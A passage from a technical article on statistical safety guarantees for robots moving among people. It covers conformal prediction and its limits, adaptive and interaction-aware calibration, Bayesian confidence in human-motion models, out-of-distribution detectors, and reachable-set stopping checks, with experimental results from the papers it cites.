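The probability in the coverage theorem is an average over two random draws: the calibration set and the new path. A robot's engineers collect one calibration set and then use the same radius thousands of times, so they need to know how far that particular radius might fall short. Pasche and colleagues give the distribution. For a continuous score, the true violation rate V of a tube from one calibration set follows

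V ~ Beta(l, n + 1 − l), where l = ⌊(n + 1)δ⌋

and the brackets now mean rounding down. Its average is l/(n + 1), which is at most δ.

Take n = 999 and δ = 0.001. Then l = 1, the radius is the largest of the 999 scores, and the formula simplifies to

P(V > v) = (1 − v)⁹⁹⁹

About 37% of calibration sets give a tube with a violation rate v above the stated 0.001. About 5% (0.997⁹⁹⁹) give one with v above 0.003, which means people leave the tube more than three times as often as stated.

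This is the rule of three again, which gives the 2,995 paths in the table for a certificate error α of 5%. More data also reduces the spread. With 99,999 paths and δ = 0.001, only one calibration set in twenty gives a violation rate above 0.00117.

### Good coverage on average

The theorem guarantees marginal coverage, which is coverage averaged over all the situations the robot meets. As with the roadworks earlier, a good average can hide a dangerous situation. Suppose people step out from behind a parked bus in 1% of windows, and leave the tube in 10% of those windows and never otherwise. The guarantee then holds with δ = 0.001, but the violation rate when someone steps out is 10%, a hundred times higher. Barber and colleagues give a medical example: a doctor's 95% intervals could be wrong for every patient under 25 if they were right often enough for everyone older.

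Conditional coverage would rule this out by requiring

P(violation | the situation is x) ≤ δ for almost every x

Vovk (2012) and Lei and Wasserman (2014) proved that no useful method can guarantee this without assumptions about the distribution. When x includes continuous quantities such as speed, distance and heading, the exact same situation never occurs twice. However many paths the engineers record, people might behave differently in some tiny range of situations that the recordings missed. A method that must work for every possible distribution has to allow for this everywhere, so its regions have infinite expected size at almost every x. The exceptions are values of x that recur exactly with positive probability, such as a category from a fixed list.

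Barber and colleagues then considered a weaker condition, which requires a violation rate of at most δ in every group of situations that makes up at least a share ε of the total, without needing a list of the groups in advance. Marginal coverage at the stricter level δ × ε is enough, because a group with share ε and a violation rate above δ would by itself push the average above δ × ε. With δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.1, this means using a 99.5% region instead of a 95% one. They proved that no method that works for every distribution can produce substantially smaller regions on average. Achieving a δ of 10⁻⁸ in every group with at least a 1% share would therefore take regions about as wide as those for a marginal violation rate of 10⁻¹⁰, which require ten billion calibration paths.

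Despite these results, engineers may still be able to approximate conditional coverage in practice. If people's behaviour changes gradually as the situation changes, engineers can estimate the errors in one situation from data on similar ones, and the estimates improve with more data. But this assumption about people could fail where a small change in the situation sharply changes what they do, such as when a driver has just enough room to overtake.

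### Separate radii for known scenarios

Engineers can guarantee coverage in each situation on a fixed list by calibrating separately for each one. If one situation makes up 1% of windows and δ = 0.001, they need 999 paths from that situation, or about 100,000 paths in all. Stricter marginal coverage can give the same guarantee with about as many paths, but it widens the tube in every situation, whereas separate calibration keeps it narrow in the common ones.

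*Scenario-aware Uncertainty Quantification for Trajectory Prediction with Statistical Guarantees* did this for four kinds of driving in nuPlan, a dataset of more than 1,300 hours of driving. GameFormer, a transformer network, predicted several possible paths for each vehicle over the next 8 seconds. To avoid dividing δ over the time steps, the researchers used a copula, a function that describes how errors at different moments depend on each other. The table gives the average area of the region at one moment and the share of vehicles that stayed inside throughout.

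| Scenario | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal driving | 29 m², 91.1% | 96 m², 96.9% | 529 m², 99.0% |
| Roundabout | 41 m², 84.8% | 118 m², 92.8% | 390 m², 96.5% |
| Lane change | 69 m², 82.7% | 233 m², 88.3% | 657 m², 93.7% |
| Intersection | 303 m², 83.0% | 691 m², 91.6% | 1,312 m², 95.8% |

At δ = 0.2, the region at an intersection was ten times as large as in normal driving. A single radius for all driving would have been too wide on open roads, too narrow at intersections, or both.

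Vehicles changing lanes left the regions slightly more often than intended, 11.7% of the time instead of 10%, and 6.3% instead of 5%. A vehicle counted as covered if it stayed inside the region around any one of its predicted paths, so a planner would have to avoid all of those regions to benefit from the stated coverage. The labels are also rough, as the "roundabout" category consists of places where vehicles pick up and drop off passengers.

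The size of the regions is a more serious problem. A region of 1,312 m² has the area of a circle with a radius of about 20 metres, which would cover most intersections. The researchers separately estimated how much of each 8-second forecast remained reliable enough to use. In normal driving, the usable part fell from 3.9 seconds at δ = 0.2 to 0.3 seconds at δ = 0.05, and a δ of 0.05 is still five million times the target of 10⁻⁸.

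Scenario-wise calibration also works only for scenarios that engineers thought to list and that the car can recognise in time. Within each category the guarantee is still an average, so coverage can be far lower at an intersection with a hidden cycle path than at intersections in general.

### When the robot changes how people move

All of these guarantees fail if people's behaviour in use differs from the calibration data. A simple bound shows how sensitive a small δ is. If d is the total variation distance between the two distributions of scores, meaning the largest difference in the probability that they give to any event, then

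P(violation in use) ≤ δ + d

A change that affects one path in a million can raise the violation rate by up to 10⁻⁶. This is negligible for δ = 0.05, but for δ = 10⁻⁸ it could increase the rate a hundredfold.

The robot is one cause of such a change, because its tube affects its plan, its plan affects how people move, and their movement determines how wide the tube should have been. Recordings of pedestrians crossing in front of a slow car are not exchangeable with what happens when the car accelerates. Collecting new recordings with the new plan doesn't solve this, because they give a different tube radius, which leads to another plan. Adaptive methods such as the one in *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Motion Planning among Dynamic Agents* update the radius while the robot is moving, but they guarantee coverage only as a long-run average.

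*Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) deals with this loop by simulating it before the robot moves. The planner first makes a plan as if its predictions were perfect. A simulator then simulates the crowd several times, with people reacting to that plan, and the differences between predicted and simulated positions give a radius for each time step. The planner makes a new plan with these radii, and the cycle repeats until the plan settles or the number of rounds reaches a limit.

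The guarantee requires the loop to converge, so that the final plan causes the same behaviour as the one before it. It also requires the simulated people to behave like real ones. Huang and colleagues set δ at 0.05 for each person at each of five steps, which together cover 1.25 seconds. By Boole's inequality, one person stays inside the tube for all five steps with probability at least

1 − 5 × 0.05 = 0.75

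For ten people together, the bound is 1 − 50 × 0.05 = −1.5, which guarantees nothing. A joint guarantee of 99% would need a δ of 0.0002 for each person and step, which requires at least 4,999 calibration errors.

In 100 simulated runs with ten people, individuals stayed inside their tubes 93% of the time with the new method. Huang and colleagues implemented the earlier method of Lindemann and colleagues by calibrating the radii in advance on crowds without a robot, and its figure was 85%. Ignoring the robot therefore lowered coverage, but both figures are well above the guaranteed 75%, so the experiment does not show that the older guarantee failed. The higher coverage did not reduce collisions. The robot reached its goal without a collision in 98 runs with the new method and 99 with the old one, a difference too small to be meaningful.

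The simulator and the tests both used ORCA, a standard rule for how simulated walkers avoid one another. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that this probably explains why a single round worked about as well as ten, and they expect real people to require more rounds. The size of the calibration set also made little difference, with two simulated episodes giving the same average coverage as 64. That is reassuring at δ = 0.05, but it gives no information about rare behaviour, which ORCA's walkers may never show. If the planner finds no feasible plan, the robot follows its most recent feasible one, and the guarantee expires once that plan is older than the prediction window.

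### Adding a margin for each change of plan

Huang and colleagues' method gives a guarantee only once the loop has converged, which may never happen. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues give a guarantee for every round by adding a margin for the largest effect that a change of plan could have on people.

The robot starts with a radius r large enough to be safe. It carries out its plan many times, and engineers calculate a new conformal radius q from how people moved. That radius is valid for the old plan. If they simply switched to q, the robot would drive closer, people would react differently, and q might be too small. So the next radius has to satisfy

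r_next ≥ q + κ × |r_next − r|

Here κ is the product of two sensitivities: how much the robot's plan changes when the radius changes, and how far people's paths move when the plan changes. If q is smaller than r, the smallest radius that satisfies the condition is

r_next = (q + κr) / (1 + κ)

For instance, if the robot starts at r = 2 metres, people's movements give q = 1 metre, and κ = 0.5, the next radius is 1.33 metres. If q stays at 1 metre, the radius after that is 1.11 metres. The radius shrinks in steps, and the robot uses new data to check each step before taking the next. If q turns out larger than r, the radius has to grow by more than the difference, to (q − κr)/(1 − κ), and this has a solution only if κ is below 1. The proof that the radius converges requires κ below 1/3.

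The method also controls the risk of an unlucky calibration set. It calibrates at a stricter level,

δ′ = δ − √( ln(1/α) / 2n )

With δ = 0.1, α = 0.05 and n = 1,000, δ′ is about 0.061, so the radius is the 940th smallest score instead of the 901st. The correction is convenient at δ = 0.1, but it requires far more paths when δ is small. Because δ′ must be positive, n has to exceed ln(1/α)/(2δ²), which is 1.5 million paths for δ = 0.001 and 1.5 × 10¹⁶ for δ = 10⁻⁸. The exact Beta distribution would need only 300 million paths for δ = 10⁻⁸, so most of that requirement comes from the choice of correction. Each round also brings a new risk of a wrong certificate. Over twenty rounds at α = 0.05, the chance of at least one wrong certificate is about 64% if the rounds are independent.

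The 2025 preprint's case study simulates a car and one pedestrian over five steps of 0.1 seconds, with 1,000 runs in each round. The pedestrian moves away from the car at up to 1 metre per second, but the predictor has no information about this. The radius and the plan's objective value settled after a few rounds, and coverage held throughout at δ = 0.1. The published version adds a quadcopter.

The proof assumes that a small change in the robot's controls can change a person's path only by a proportionally small amount. The simulated pedestrian fits that assumption, because the force that pushes it away varies smoothly with distance. A real pedestrian at the kerb decides either to cross or to wait, and a slightly slower car could change that decision, moving the path by several metres. κ would then be very large or have no finite value. Even in the simulation, κ was sometimes above 1. Mirzaeedodangeh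 and colleagues estimated it by repeating runs with slightly different controls, but nobody can replay a real pedestrian's decision in that way. They treated the estimate as a tuning parameter, which they acknowledge departs from the theory.

*Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (November 2026) extends this approach to teams of robots. It also limits how much each update can change the errors, so it too needs a bound on how strongly others respond.

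### Generating calibration data for new conditions

People's behaviour can also change for reasons unrelated to the robot, such as heavier traffic or poor visibility. Rahaman and colleagues assume that the robot can measure a quantity that tracks the change. They train a diffusion model to generate synthetic prediction errors for any value of that measurement. During operation, the robot takes the measurement, generates several hundred synthetic errors for the current conditions, and calculates a conformal radius from them. It adds a margin to the radius to account for the difference between synthetic and real errors.

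The guarantee holds if engineers know an upper limit on that difference. Rahaman and colleagues note that engineers can't know this limit without prior knowledge, so they estimate it from a few real paths recorded under the same conditions. If there are no such paths, they use paths from the most similar conditions available.

The tests used an ORCA simulation of a two-lane corridor with two moving obstacles, with δ = 0.1. The robot measured the obstacles' average sideways speed. The diffusion model was trained on five sets of conditions and tested on these and five others in between. When the robot followed a fixed plan, safety violations were frequent with radii from the original data, and some still occurred with synthetic errors without the extra margin. With the margin, the regions reached the intended 90% coverage in all ten conditions, and the robot was almost always safe. Replanning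 prevented many collisions even when coverage was poor, because the robot could react to new observations. Generating 500 to 1,000 errors and planning took under half a second per step.

Synthetic data removes the limit on sample size, but the tail of a diffusion model's output may still not match people's behaviour, and the margin can't correct this. Rahaman and colleagues measure the mismatch with a distance that depends on how far the most extreme errors have to move for the two to match. A few recorded paths can't put an upper bound on that distance if one driver in a million behaves in a way that none of the paths shows. Rahaman and colleagues also leave shifts caused by the robot's own behaviour to future work.

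### Limiting the expected size of an error

A violation by a centimetre and a violation by five metres count the same in conformal prediction. Conformal risk control replaces the yes-or-no violation with a loss that can measure how bad the error is, and it limits the average loss. If λ is the safety margin, L_i(λ) is the loss on calibration case i, B is the largest possible loss and c is the chosen risk level, engineers use the smallest λ for which

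( L₁(λ) + … + L_n(λ) + B ) / (n + 1) ≤ c

The extra B accounts for the largest possible loss on the new case. If the loss is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, this is split conformal prediction with δ = c. There is again a minimum sample size, because B/(n + 1) can't exceed c.

Gonzales, Mizuta and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Probabilistic Planning for Human-Robot Interaction using Conformal Risk Control*, combine this with a control barrier function, a number h that is positive while the robot is safe. They use the squared distance to the person minus 1 m², so h reaches zero at a distance of 1 metre. A safety filter makes the smallest change to the robot's intended movement that satisfies

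(rate of change of h) + h ≥ 0

The robot may approach quickly while it is far away but must slow down as h gets small. The rate of change depends on the person's next movement, so the filter uses a prediction and requires the left side to be at least λ instead of 0. The loss is the amount by which the prediction error exceeds λ.

A limit on the average loss is not yet a limit on the probability of danger. Gonzales and colleagues connect the two with Markov's inequality:

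P(loss > ε) ≤ (c + d) / ε

Here d allows for distribution shift. They say it is hard to calculate in practice but likely to be small if behaviour changes gradually. They chose c = 0.01 and aimed for 99% safety at each step, so even with d = 0 the theorem requires an extra margin of ε = 1. For a robot and person standing still, this raises the minimum distance from 1 metre to 1.4 metres, before adding λ. If c stayed at 0.01 and the permitted probability fell to 10⁻⁸, ε would be a million and the minimum distance would be a kilometre. Lowering c instead would require hundreds of millions of calibration cases unless B were small. The filter in their printed algorithm applies λ but not ε.

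To allow for gradual change, the method gives older calibration cases less weight, multiplying the weight by a factor ρ at each step back through the data. The weights can't add up to more than ρ/(1 − ρ), so if ρ = 0.99, even unlimited data counts for fewer than 99 cases, and c can't go below 0.01 × B.

A neural network then learns to choose λ from the current positions and the predicted barrier value. The next table compares this adjusted margin with a fixed margin, the same filter with no margin, and a planner that samples many possible movements. The crowd results are averages over 500 simulated runs, and the head-on results come from 100 runs with one person in a corridor.

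| Method | Crowd: collisions | Crowd: safety breaches | Crowd: goal reached | Head-on: collisions | Head-on: safety breaches | Head-on: goal reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier filter, no margin | 38.8% | 81.4% | 96.4% | 16% | 57% | 100% |
| Fixed margin | 10.2% | 49.0% | 31.6% | 0% | 1% | 14% |
| Adjusted margin | 3.0% | 53.2% | 84.8% | 2% | 15% | 78% |
| Sampling planner | 34.4% | 81.2% | 77.6% | not tested | not tested | not tested |

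The adjusted margin cut collisions in the crowd by more than 90%, and the robot still reached its goal in most runs. The fixed margin was safest in the corridor, but the robot reached its goal in only 14% of runs there with that margin.

The 99% guarantee applies to a single step of 0.1 seconds, so breaches in 53% of runs don't necessarily contradict it. If each of the 80 steps in an 8-second run had an independent 1% chance of a breach, 55% of runs would contain at least one. Gonzales and colleagues acknowledge that the robot did not quite meet the 99% level, and they attribute this to errors in the network that chooses λ. The coverage theorem applies to a margin calculated from the calibration scores, not to a network's approximation of that margin.

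Gonzales and colleagues generated the crowd's behaviour with a diffusion model they trained on recordings of pedestrians with no robot present. Their theory allows for people responding to the robot's actions, but their implementation doesn't model this. The results therefore don't show how well the margin would hold if real pedestrians reacted to the robot.

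## Lowering confidence while the robot is operating

Engineers calibrate a conformal region before the robot sets off, so the region stays the same width when someone starts to behave unlike the people in the recordings. But the robot keeps measuring where that person goes and can compare each measurement with its prediction. Several methods use this comparison to widen predictions that are failing and narrow them again once they improve.

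### The Boltzmann model of a person's choices

Fisac and colleagues built their quadcopter's predictions on the Boltzmann model, also known as the noisy-rational model. It gives every possible step u from position x a value Q, and makes steps with a higher value exponentially more likely:

P(u | x, β) = exp(β × Q(x, u)) / Σ exp(β × Q(x, u′))

The sum runs over all possible steps u′, so that the probabilities add up to 1. For a person walking to a known goal, Q is minus the length of the journey if it begins with that step:

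Q(x, u) = −(length of the step) − (remaining distance to the goal after it)

A half-metre step directly away from the goal makes the total journey a metre longer than a half-metre step straight towards it, because the person has to walk back. The value of the step away is therefore lower by 1.

β is usually called the rationality coefficient. The modeled person picks steps at random when β = 0 and almost always takes the best step when β is very high. Fisac and colleagues instead interpret β as confidence in the model. When people walk round the unmapped coffee spill, for example, the model explains their path badly and β should fall. It can also fall because of an unknown destination, an unseen obstacle or a person pacing about on the phone, and engineers don't have to list these causes in advance. However, a low β only spreads the prediction in all directions and doesn't show where the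 person will go.

### Updating β after each step

The software keeps a belief b(β), which is a probability for each of about ten values of β. After each observed step u, it applies Bayes' rule:

new b(β) = P(u | x, β) × b(β) / Σ P(u | x, β′) × b(β′)

The robot raises the probability of the β values that made the observed step likely and lowers the probability of the others. The next prediction averages over all values of β, weighted by the new belief. The same calculation can cover several possible destinations, using a joint belief over β and the destination.

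For example, suppose β can only be 10 or 0.05, and the engineers start out 99% confident that it is 10. The person can step half a metre towards the goal or away from it, and steps away.

| | β = 10 | β = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Belief before the step | 99% | 1% |
| Probability of a step away under this β | 0.0045% | 48.8% |
| Contribution to the overall prediction | 0.0045% | 0.488% |
| Belief after the step | 0.9% | 99.1% |

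The robot adapts after a single deviation. Its belief in the confident model falls from 99% to 0.9%, and its predicted probability of another step away rises from 0.49% to 48%.

The 0.49% is much less trustworthy, because nearly all of it comes from the engineers' choice of a 1% belief in β = 0.05. If they had set that belief to one in a million, the predicted probability of the first step away would have been about a hundred times lower. The belief in the confident model would still have been about 99% after that step, and would have fallen below 1% only after a second step away.

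In this example, each normal step towards the goal roughly doubles the odds in favour of β = 10, so about 14 such steps undo the effect of one deviation. After a few minutes of normal walking, the belief in β = 0.05 would be so small that the robot would need to see several deviations before it reacted. Fisac and colleagues prevent this by moving the belief slightly towards equal probabilities between measurements. If the software moves it 1% of the way each time, the belief in β = 0.05 settles at about 1%, however long the person walks normally. The predicted probability of the first surprise then depends on this smoothing rate, which is also a design choice. To set it correctly, engineers would have to know how often people turn round.

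The small initial belief also has little effect on the planner. With a collision limit of 1%, a 1% belief in erratic behaviour cannot rule out a position by itself, because it adds at most 1% to the computed risk there. The planner therefore relies almost entirely on the confident model until the person first deviates. The quadcopter then needs enough time to move. A person who turns towards it from a metre away reaches it in about a second, and the quadcopter can fly only 25 cm in that time.

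### From one moment to a whole path

If the prediction is right, the probability of a collision at any given moment is at most the probability that the person is inside the enlarged rectangle at that moment. This holds wherever the quadcopter is within its tracking box, which is defined by the worst-case tracking bound.

Fisac and colleagues then use the largest of these single-moment values as the estimate for the whole path. They start from the exact probability of no collision, which is a product of the probabilities of no collision at each moment, given none at the moments already considered. They then replace all but one of the factors by 1, because movement is continuous and someone who is clear of the robot now will probably be clear of it a fraction of a second later. Repeating this with a different factor kept each time gives a lower bound on the probability of collision for each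 moment, and the largest is the closest to the true risk. Because the estimate is a lower bound, it errs towards understating the risk even if the belief about β is correct.

### What the quadcopter tests showed

Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people, with 16 walks in each of three set-ups. They replayed every recording while a simulated quadcopter crossed the same space, so the people could not react to it. They compared the inferred β with fixed values of 10 and 0.05, and measured safety by the smallest horizontal distance between the quadcopter and the person.

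| Set-up | Smallest distance to the person | Quadcopter's travel time |
|---|---|---|
| Straight walk to a known goal | Similar for all three | Similar for all three |
| Coffee spill missing from the robot's map | Largest with inferred β | Shortest with inferred β |
| Two known goals, then an unknown one | Similar for all three | Several seconds shorter with inferred β |

Inferring β improved results when the model was wrong and did not worsen them when it was right, though it improved safety in only one set-up. The tests are too small to check the 1% limit. Even 48 runs without a collision would show only, with 95% confidence, that the collision rate is below about 6% per run.

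In the coffee-spill test, the robot with the least confidence (β = 0.05) surprisingly came closer to people than the one that inferred β. One possible reason is that the planner computes risk from the probability in a small rectangle. The flying area was 3.66 metres square, and a prediction spread evenly over it puts less than 1% in any square narrower than about 37 cm. The square that the quadcopter had to avoid was 30 cm wide before the tracking margin was added. A very uncertain prediction can therefore push the computed risk below the limit almost everywhere, which allows the planner to choose paths closer to people. A confidence tube doesn't have this problem, because it must contain the person with probability 1 − δ and so grows as the prediction spreads.

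### A faster version for several people

Earlier robots were slow and limited to one or two people because updating the full probability map takes a long time. *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (Lu, Bui and colleagues, 2025) replaces the map with 8,192 simulated walkers. Each walker has a β and a goal sampled from the current belief, and takes random steps according to the Boltzmann model. A graphics processor moves all the walkers at once.

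Predicting ten steps for one person took 0.008 seconds, or about 125 predictions a second. This was 300 times as fast as a plain Python program and about 30 times as fast as a compiled version, both running on an ordinary processor. In a 9.6 by 5.4 metre room, the system made 11 predictions a second for five people while a wheeled robot drove among them at an average of 0.7 metres per second. With two people and a different planner, the robot reached 1.1 metres per second, more than four times the quadcopter's top speed.

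With several people in the room, the predictions covered most of the free floor and the robot became too cautious, an instance of the freezing robot problem. Lu and colleagues therefore gave fast movements almost no probability when the camera detected that a person was standing still. This freed space, but it also made the model more confident that a stationary person would not suddenly set off. The planner was also more permissive, penalising only positions where the computed collision probability was at least 10%.

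Lu and colleagues report near-misses, which they attribute to tracking errors and a mismatch between the model and real behaviour. They left out the worst-case tracking margin and suggest adding it. They also saw people change course in response to the robot, which the model doesn't account for. More computing power makes the robot react sooner, but it doesn't improve the estimated probability of the first surprise. With 8,192 walkers, one walker represents a probability of about 10⁻⁴, so the simulation can't resolve the far tail either.

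### Adjusting the region after every violation

Adaptive conformal inference changes the size of the region directly and needs no model of human choice. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, start from a conformal region and replace the fixed δ with a working level δₜ, which changes after every observation:

δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + γ × (δ − errₜ)

Here errₜ is 1 if there was a violation and 0 if there wasn't, δ is the long-run target, and γ is a step size. A violation lowers the working level, so the next region is larger. An observation inside the region raises the level slightly, and the region shrinks. With δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the step size Gibbs and Candès used, a violation lowers the level by 0.0045 and each step without a violation raises it by 0.0005. Nine such steps therefore cancel one violation. A larger γ makes the region adapt faster but also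 fluctuate more in size.

If the working level falls below zero, the region becomes infinite and the next observation can't be a violation. The level therefore can't keep falling, and this gives the guarantee for any T steps from the start:

|violations/T − δ| ≤ (max(δ₁, 1 − δ₁) + γ) / (γT)

The bound follows from the update rule alone, so it holds however people behave, even if their behaviour changes abruptly. Gibbs and Candès tested the method on share prices under shifting market conditions. For the mortgage company Fannie Mae, a fixed level failed badly during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive method kept two-year average coverage close to the 90% target.

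The guarantee takes a long time to become useful. With a starting level of 0.1 and γ = 0.005, the right-hand side is 181/T. After 1,000 steps, it still allows a violation rate of 28%, and it takes 18,100 steps to guarantee a rate within one percentage point of the target. The proof also gives a tighter limit in the dangerous direction, of at most 21 more violations than the target rate would produce. But starting from 0.1, the person could leave the region 23 times in a row before the region became infinite.

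The method guarantees nothing about the probability of a violation at any single moment. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes the guarantee as weaker than the usual one, with coverage only on average over the stream of data. For example, a rule that marked the whole floor as dangerous nine times out of ten, and none of it the tenth time, would have an average coverage of exactly 90%. A robot's violations could all happen in the same kind of situation, such as when someone steps out from behind a parked bus.

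A very small δ makes the method impractical. After a violation, the method needs (1 − δ)/δ steps without another violation to reverse its adjustment, whatever the step size. At δ = 10⁻⁸, this takes about 100 million windows, or 32 years of continuous operation with 10-second windows. With γ = 0.005, the region would be infinite for nearly all of that time. Because the method widens a region only after a violation, it works best at levels where violations are common and mostly harmless.

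### Adaptive regions in simulated crowds

At δ = 0.1, the approach can help a robot get through a crowd. Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling*, simulated a robot crossing a 12-by-12-metre square with 20 people in it. They used a variant that adjusts the radius directly, running three step sizes side by side and favouring whichever has recently worked best. With the middle step size, a violation widens a person's region by 9 cm, and each time step the person stays inside narrows it by 1 cm.

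The robot's control network learned by trial and error in simulation. It received the radii as part of its input, and a limit during training discouraged it from entering the regions. The table shows the share of test runs that ended in a collision for the full method and two reduced versions, averaged over three trained networks with 1,250 runs each.

| Crowd | No adaptive regions | Regions as input only | Regions as input, with the limit |
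|---|---|---|---|
| As in training | 7.3% | 5.9% | 2.9% |
| One person in five walks at up to 2 m/s | 25.8% | 23.0% | 12.8% |
| People follow a different walking rule | 4.3% | 2.6% | 1.0% |
| People walk in groups | 28.9% | 16.9% | 5.7% |

The full method had the fewest collisions in every crowd, but the robot took about a third longer to reach its goal in familiar conditions. Giving the network the uncertainty of the predictions helped only a little in most crowds, and the limit on entering the regions accounted for much of the gain. Yao and colleagues did not test that limit with regions of a fixed size, so the comparison doesn't show how much the adaptation contributed. Even with the full method, collisions were more than four times as frequent when some people walked faster.

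Average coverage was close to the target, at 90.2% to 92.3% for predictions one to five steps ahead. Coverage was poor just after a person came into view, because the predictor had too little information and the initial radii were too small. Low coverage is a particular problem then, because people who appear suddenly are often close to the robot.

The opposite problem appeared in a demonstration with a real robot. When a person stopped behind it and stood still, the region shrank to almost nothing within about three seconds. The region was accurate while the person stayed there, but it left no margin for their first step.

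Yao and colleagues also trained one robot among simulated people who moved out of its way and another among simulated people who ignored it. The robot trained among people who ignored it collided in 2.9% of runs with such people and in 0.08% of runs with people who gave way. The robot trained among people who gave way collided in 0.9% of runs with such people, but in 49.5% of runs with people who ignored it. Both robots had adaptive regions, but widening the predictions did not make up for the second robot's learned reliance on people moving aside.

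The amount of recent data a robot collects is another constraint. Huang and colleagues also tested adaptive methods in their crowd simulations, and these gave better coverage than radii fixed in advance. But the methods used data from only the last 7.5 seconds, or 30 time steps, which the researchers considered too little. With thirty errors from one person, the conformal radius is finite only if δ is about 3% or more.

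### Keeping the region from growing without limit

An infinite region satisfies the coverage guarantee but leaves the robot no route. *CoCoNav* (Guo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) makes infinite regions less likely with an update that combines a correction after each step with a second correction based on the total excess of violations since the start. The second correction stays moderate unless the excess becomes large.

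CoCoNav also separates planning from checking. The planner avoids the regions where possible but can cross them, so it can always produce a route. A second program then checks whether that route stays outside them. If it doesn't, the program checks a short list of alternatives, such as slowing down, turning or stopping. If none passes, the robot brakes and the software records that no certified action was available.

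The guarantee limits how often the robot comes closer to a person than its chosen safety distance:

share of steps too close ≤ δ + r + share with a missed person + share with no certified action

Unlike many guarantees, this formula counts the cases where the sensors miss someone or no safe action exists. But it doesn't limit how often those cases occur, and the robot can't measure how often it misses a person during operation, because it doesn't know whom it has missed.

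The remainder r covers the early period and shrinks very slowly. After T steps it is roughly 1.57 × C / ln T, where C is a tuning constant. If C = 1, r is still about 0.11 after a million steps, which is 28 hours at ten steps a second. Halving that would take a trillion steps, or more than 3,000 years. The average may settle much sooner in practice, but with C = 1 the theorem doesn't guarantee this for any realistic period of operation.

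Guo and colleagues tested CoCoNav in a simulated area of 10 by 10 metres, with 4, 8 or 12 pedestrians and three patterns of movement. Over ten runs of each of the nine combinations, the robot reached its goal in 83 of 90 runs and had a collision in two. An earlier planner that used adaptive conformal prediction avoided most collisions but produced such large regions that it often ran out of time. With eight people walking towards the robot, the earlier planner took 102 seconds on average, compared with 39 for CoCoNav, and never succeeded within the time limit.

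In a separate comparison of update rules, with eight people moving in all directions, the older rule repeatedly gave infinite regions and the robot succeeded in two of ten runs. It succeeded in all ten with CoCoNav's rule, and in all ten with a simpler rule that used only the correction after each step. There were two collisions with each of these rules and one with the older rule. Ten runs per rule are too few to rank the rules by safety, but avoiding infinite regions did keep the robot moving. Guo and colleagues also ran the system on a four-legged robot. They note that the calibration ignores errors in perception.

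Researchers are now adapting the error score as well as the level. The University of Pennsylvania's xLab presents one such method, AdaptNC (2026), as part of its work on settings where one agent's behaviour changes how others behave.

### Recognising unfamiliar input

β inference and adaptive conformal inference both react to a prediction that has already gone wrong. A detector of unfamiliar input could act earlier, by checking whether the current camera image or recent movement resembles the training data before the robot relies on the prediction.

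In *Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees*, Thumm, Frei and colleagues (2026) added two such detectors to a robot arm that works beside a person. One checks the camera image and the other checks the sequence of body positions. Both were tested on obviously unfamiliar input. The image detector rated a tiger as less familiar than a person in 99.8% of random pairs of images. The movement detector achieved 98.6% on the same measure when the unfamiliar input was human movement with its time steps shuffled.

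But on ordinary recordings of people, filtering out the flagged inputs removed only 2 of 436 prediction failures. Thumm and colleagues had set the detectors to flag about 10% of inputs, so flagging at random would have caught about 44 failures. Nearly all the failures came from inputs the detectors classed as normal, so their success at recognising tigers was weak evidence that they would catch prediction failures.

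A flagged input also leaves the robot without a fresh prediction. The system then reuses its previous one, which reduced interruptions by 24% and increased the average position error by 1.9%. Thumm and colleagues acknowledge that the conformal guarantee doesn't cover reused predictions, because they did not calibrate it on such predictions. They argue that an old prediction is still more likely to resemble the calibration data than one made from unfamiliar input. The detectors took about two-thirds of the total computing time.

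A model's own epistemic uncertainty can provide a similar warning without a separate detector. *Toward Uncertainty-Aware, Physics-Grounded Human World Models* (Zhang and Cui, 2026) proposes using it to decide when a robot should stop relying on its estimate of a person's recent movement. The paper reports no new experiments, but in earlier tests of the body-tracking system it builds on, the flagged images had an average error of 70.3 mm, compared with 55.9 mm over all images. That 26% increase is enough to justify a wider margin, but it doesn't show that the flag would identify the rare, very large errors that determine whether a small δ holds.

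Some of those errors follow ordinary input. In Cheng and colleagues' motorway test, some cars drove for two seconds almost exactly like cars in the training data, then left their tubes. A detector given those two seconds would have had no basis for flagging them.

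## Bounding what a person can do instead of how likely it is

Engineers can replace the probability in a safety guarantee with a limit on how the person can move, such as a maximum walking speed, and make the robot safe for every movement within that limit. If the robot can stop in time for any of those movements, it doesn't have to predict a sudden swerve.

### Reachable sets and a robot that can always stop

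A reachable set contains every state a person could get to within a given time under stated limits. For someone on a flat floor who moves at no more than 1.6 metres per second, the set after t seconds is a disc of radius 1.6t metres around their starting position. The disc covers steps in every direction, so nobody has to estimate how rare an unusual one is. If the speed limit holds and the sensors have located the person correctly, δ is zero.

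After 10 seconds the disc has grown to about 800 square metres, which would leave a robot nowhere to go in most buildings. But the disc only has to cover the time the robot needs to stop. If that is 0.4 seconds, the disc's radius is 64 cm.

Thumm and colleagues built their camera-based system for robot arms on SARA shield, a safety program that works this way. At each control step, the program takes the next short piece of the planned movement and adds a braking movement to a complete stop. It then calculates all the space the person's body parts could reach during that time and all the space the robot's links will pass through. If the two don't overlap, the robot carries out the new piece. If they overlap, it continues with the last movement that passed the check, which also ends in a stop. A robot that starts at rest therefore always has a checked way of stopping, however long it runs,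 whereas the risk under a chance constraint builds up from one window to the next. The guarantee covers only contact with a moving robot, because a person can still walk into a stationary one.

### The separation distance for industrial robots

Factories use a simpler version called speed and separation monitoring, in which the robot slows down or stops as a person approaches. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016, set out how far apart the two must be. ISO (2025), the International Organization for Standardization, has since moved most of its requirements into ISO 10218-2, the safety standard for industrial robot cells, which has a mandatory annex on the separation distance. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) gives the formula from the 2016 specification. If z stands for the errors in both measured positions together, the required distance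 is

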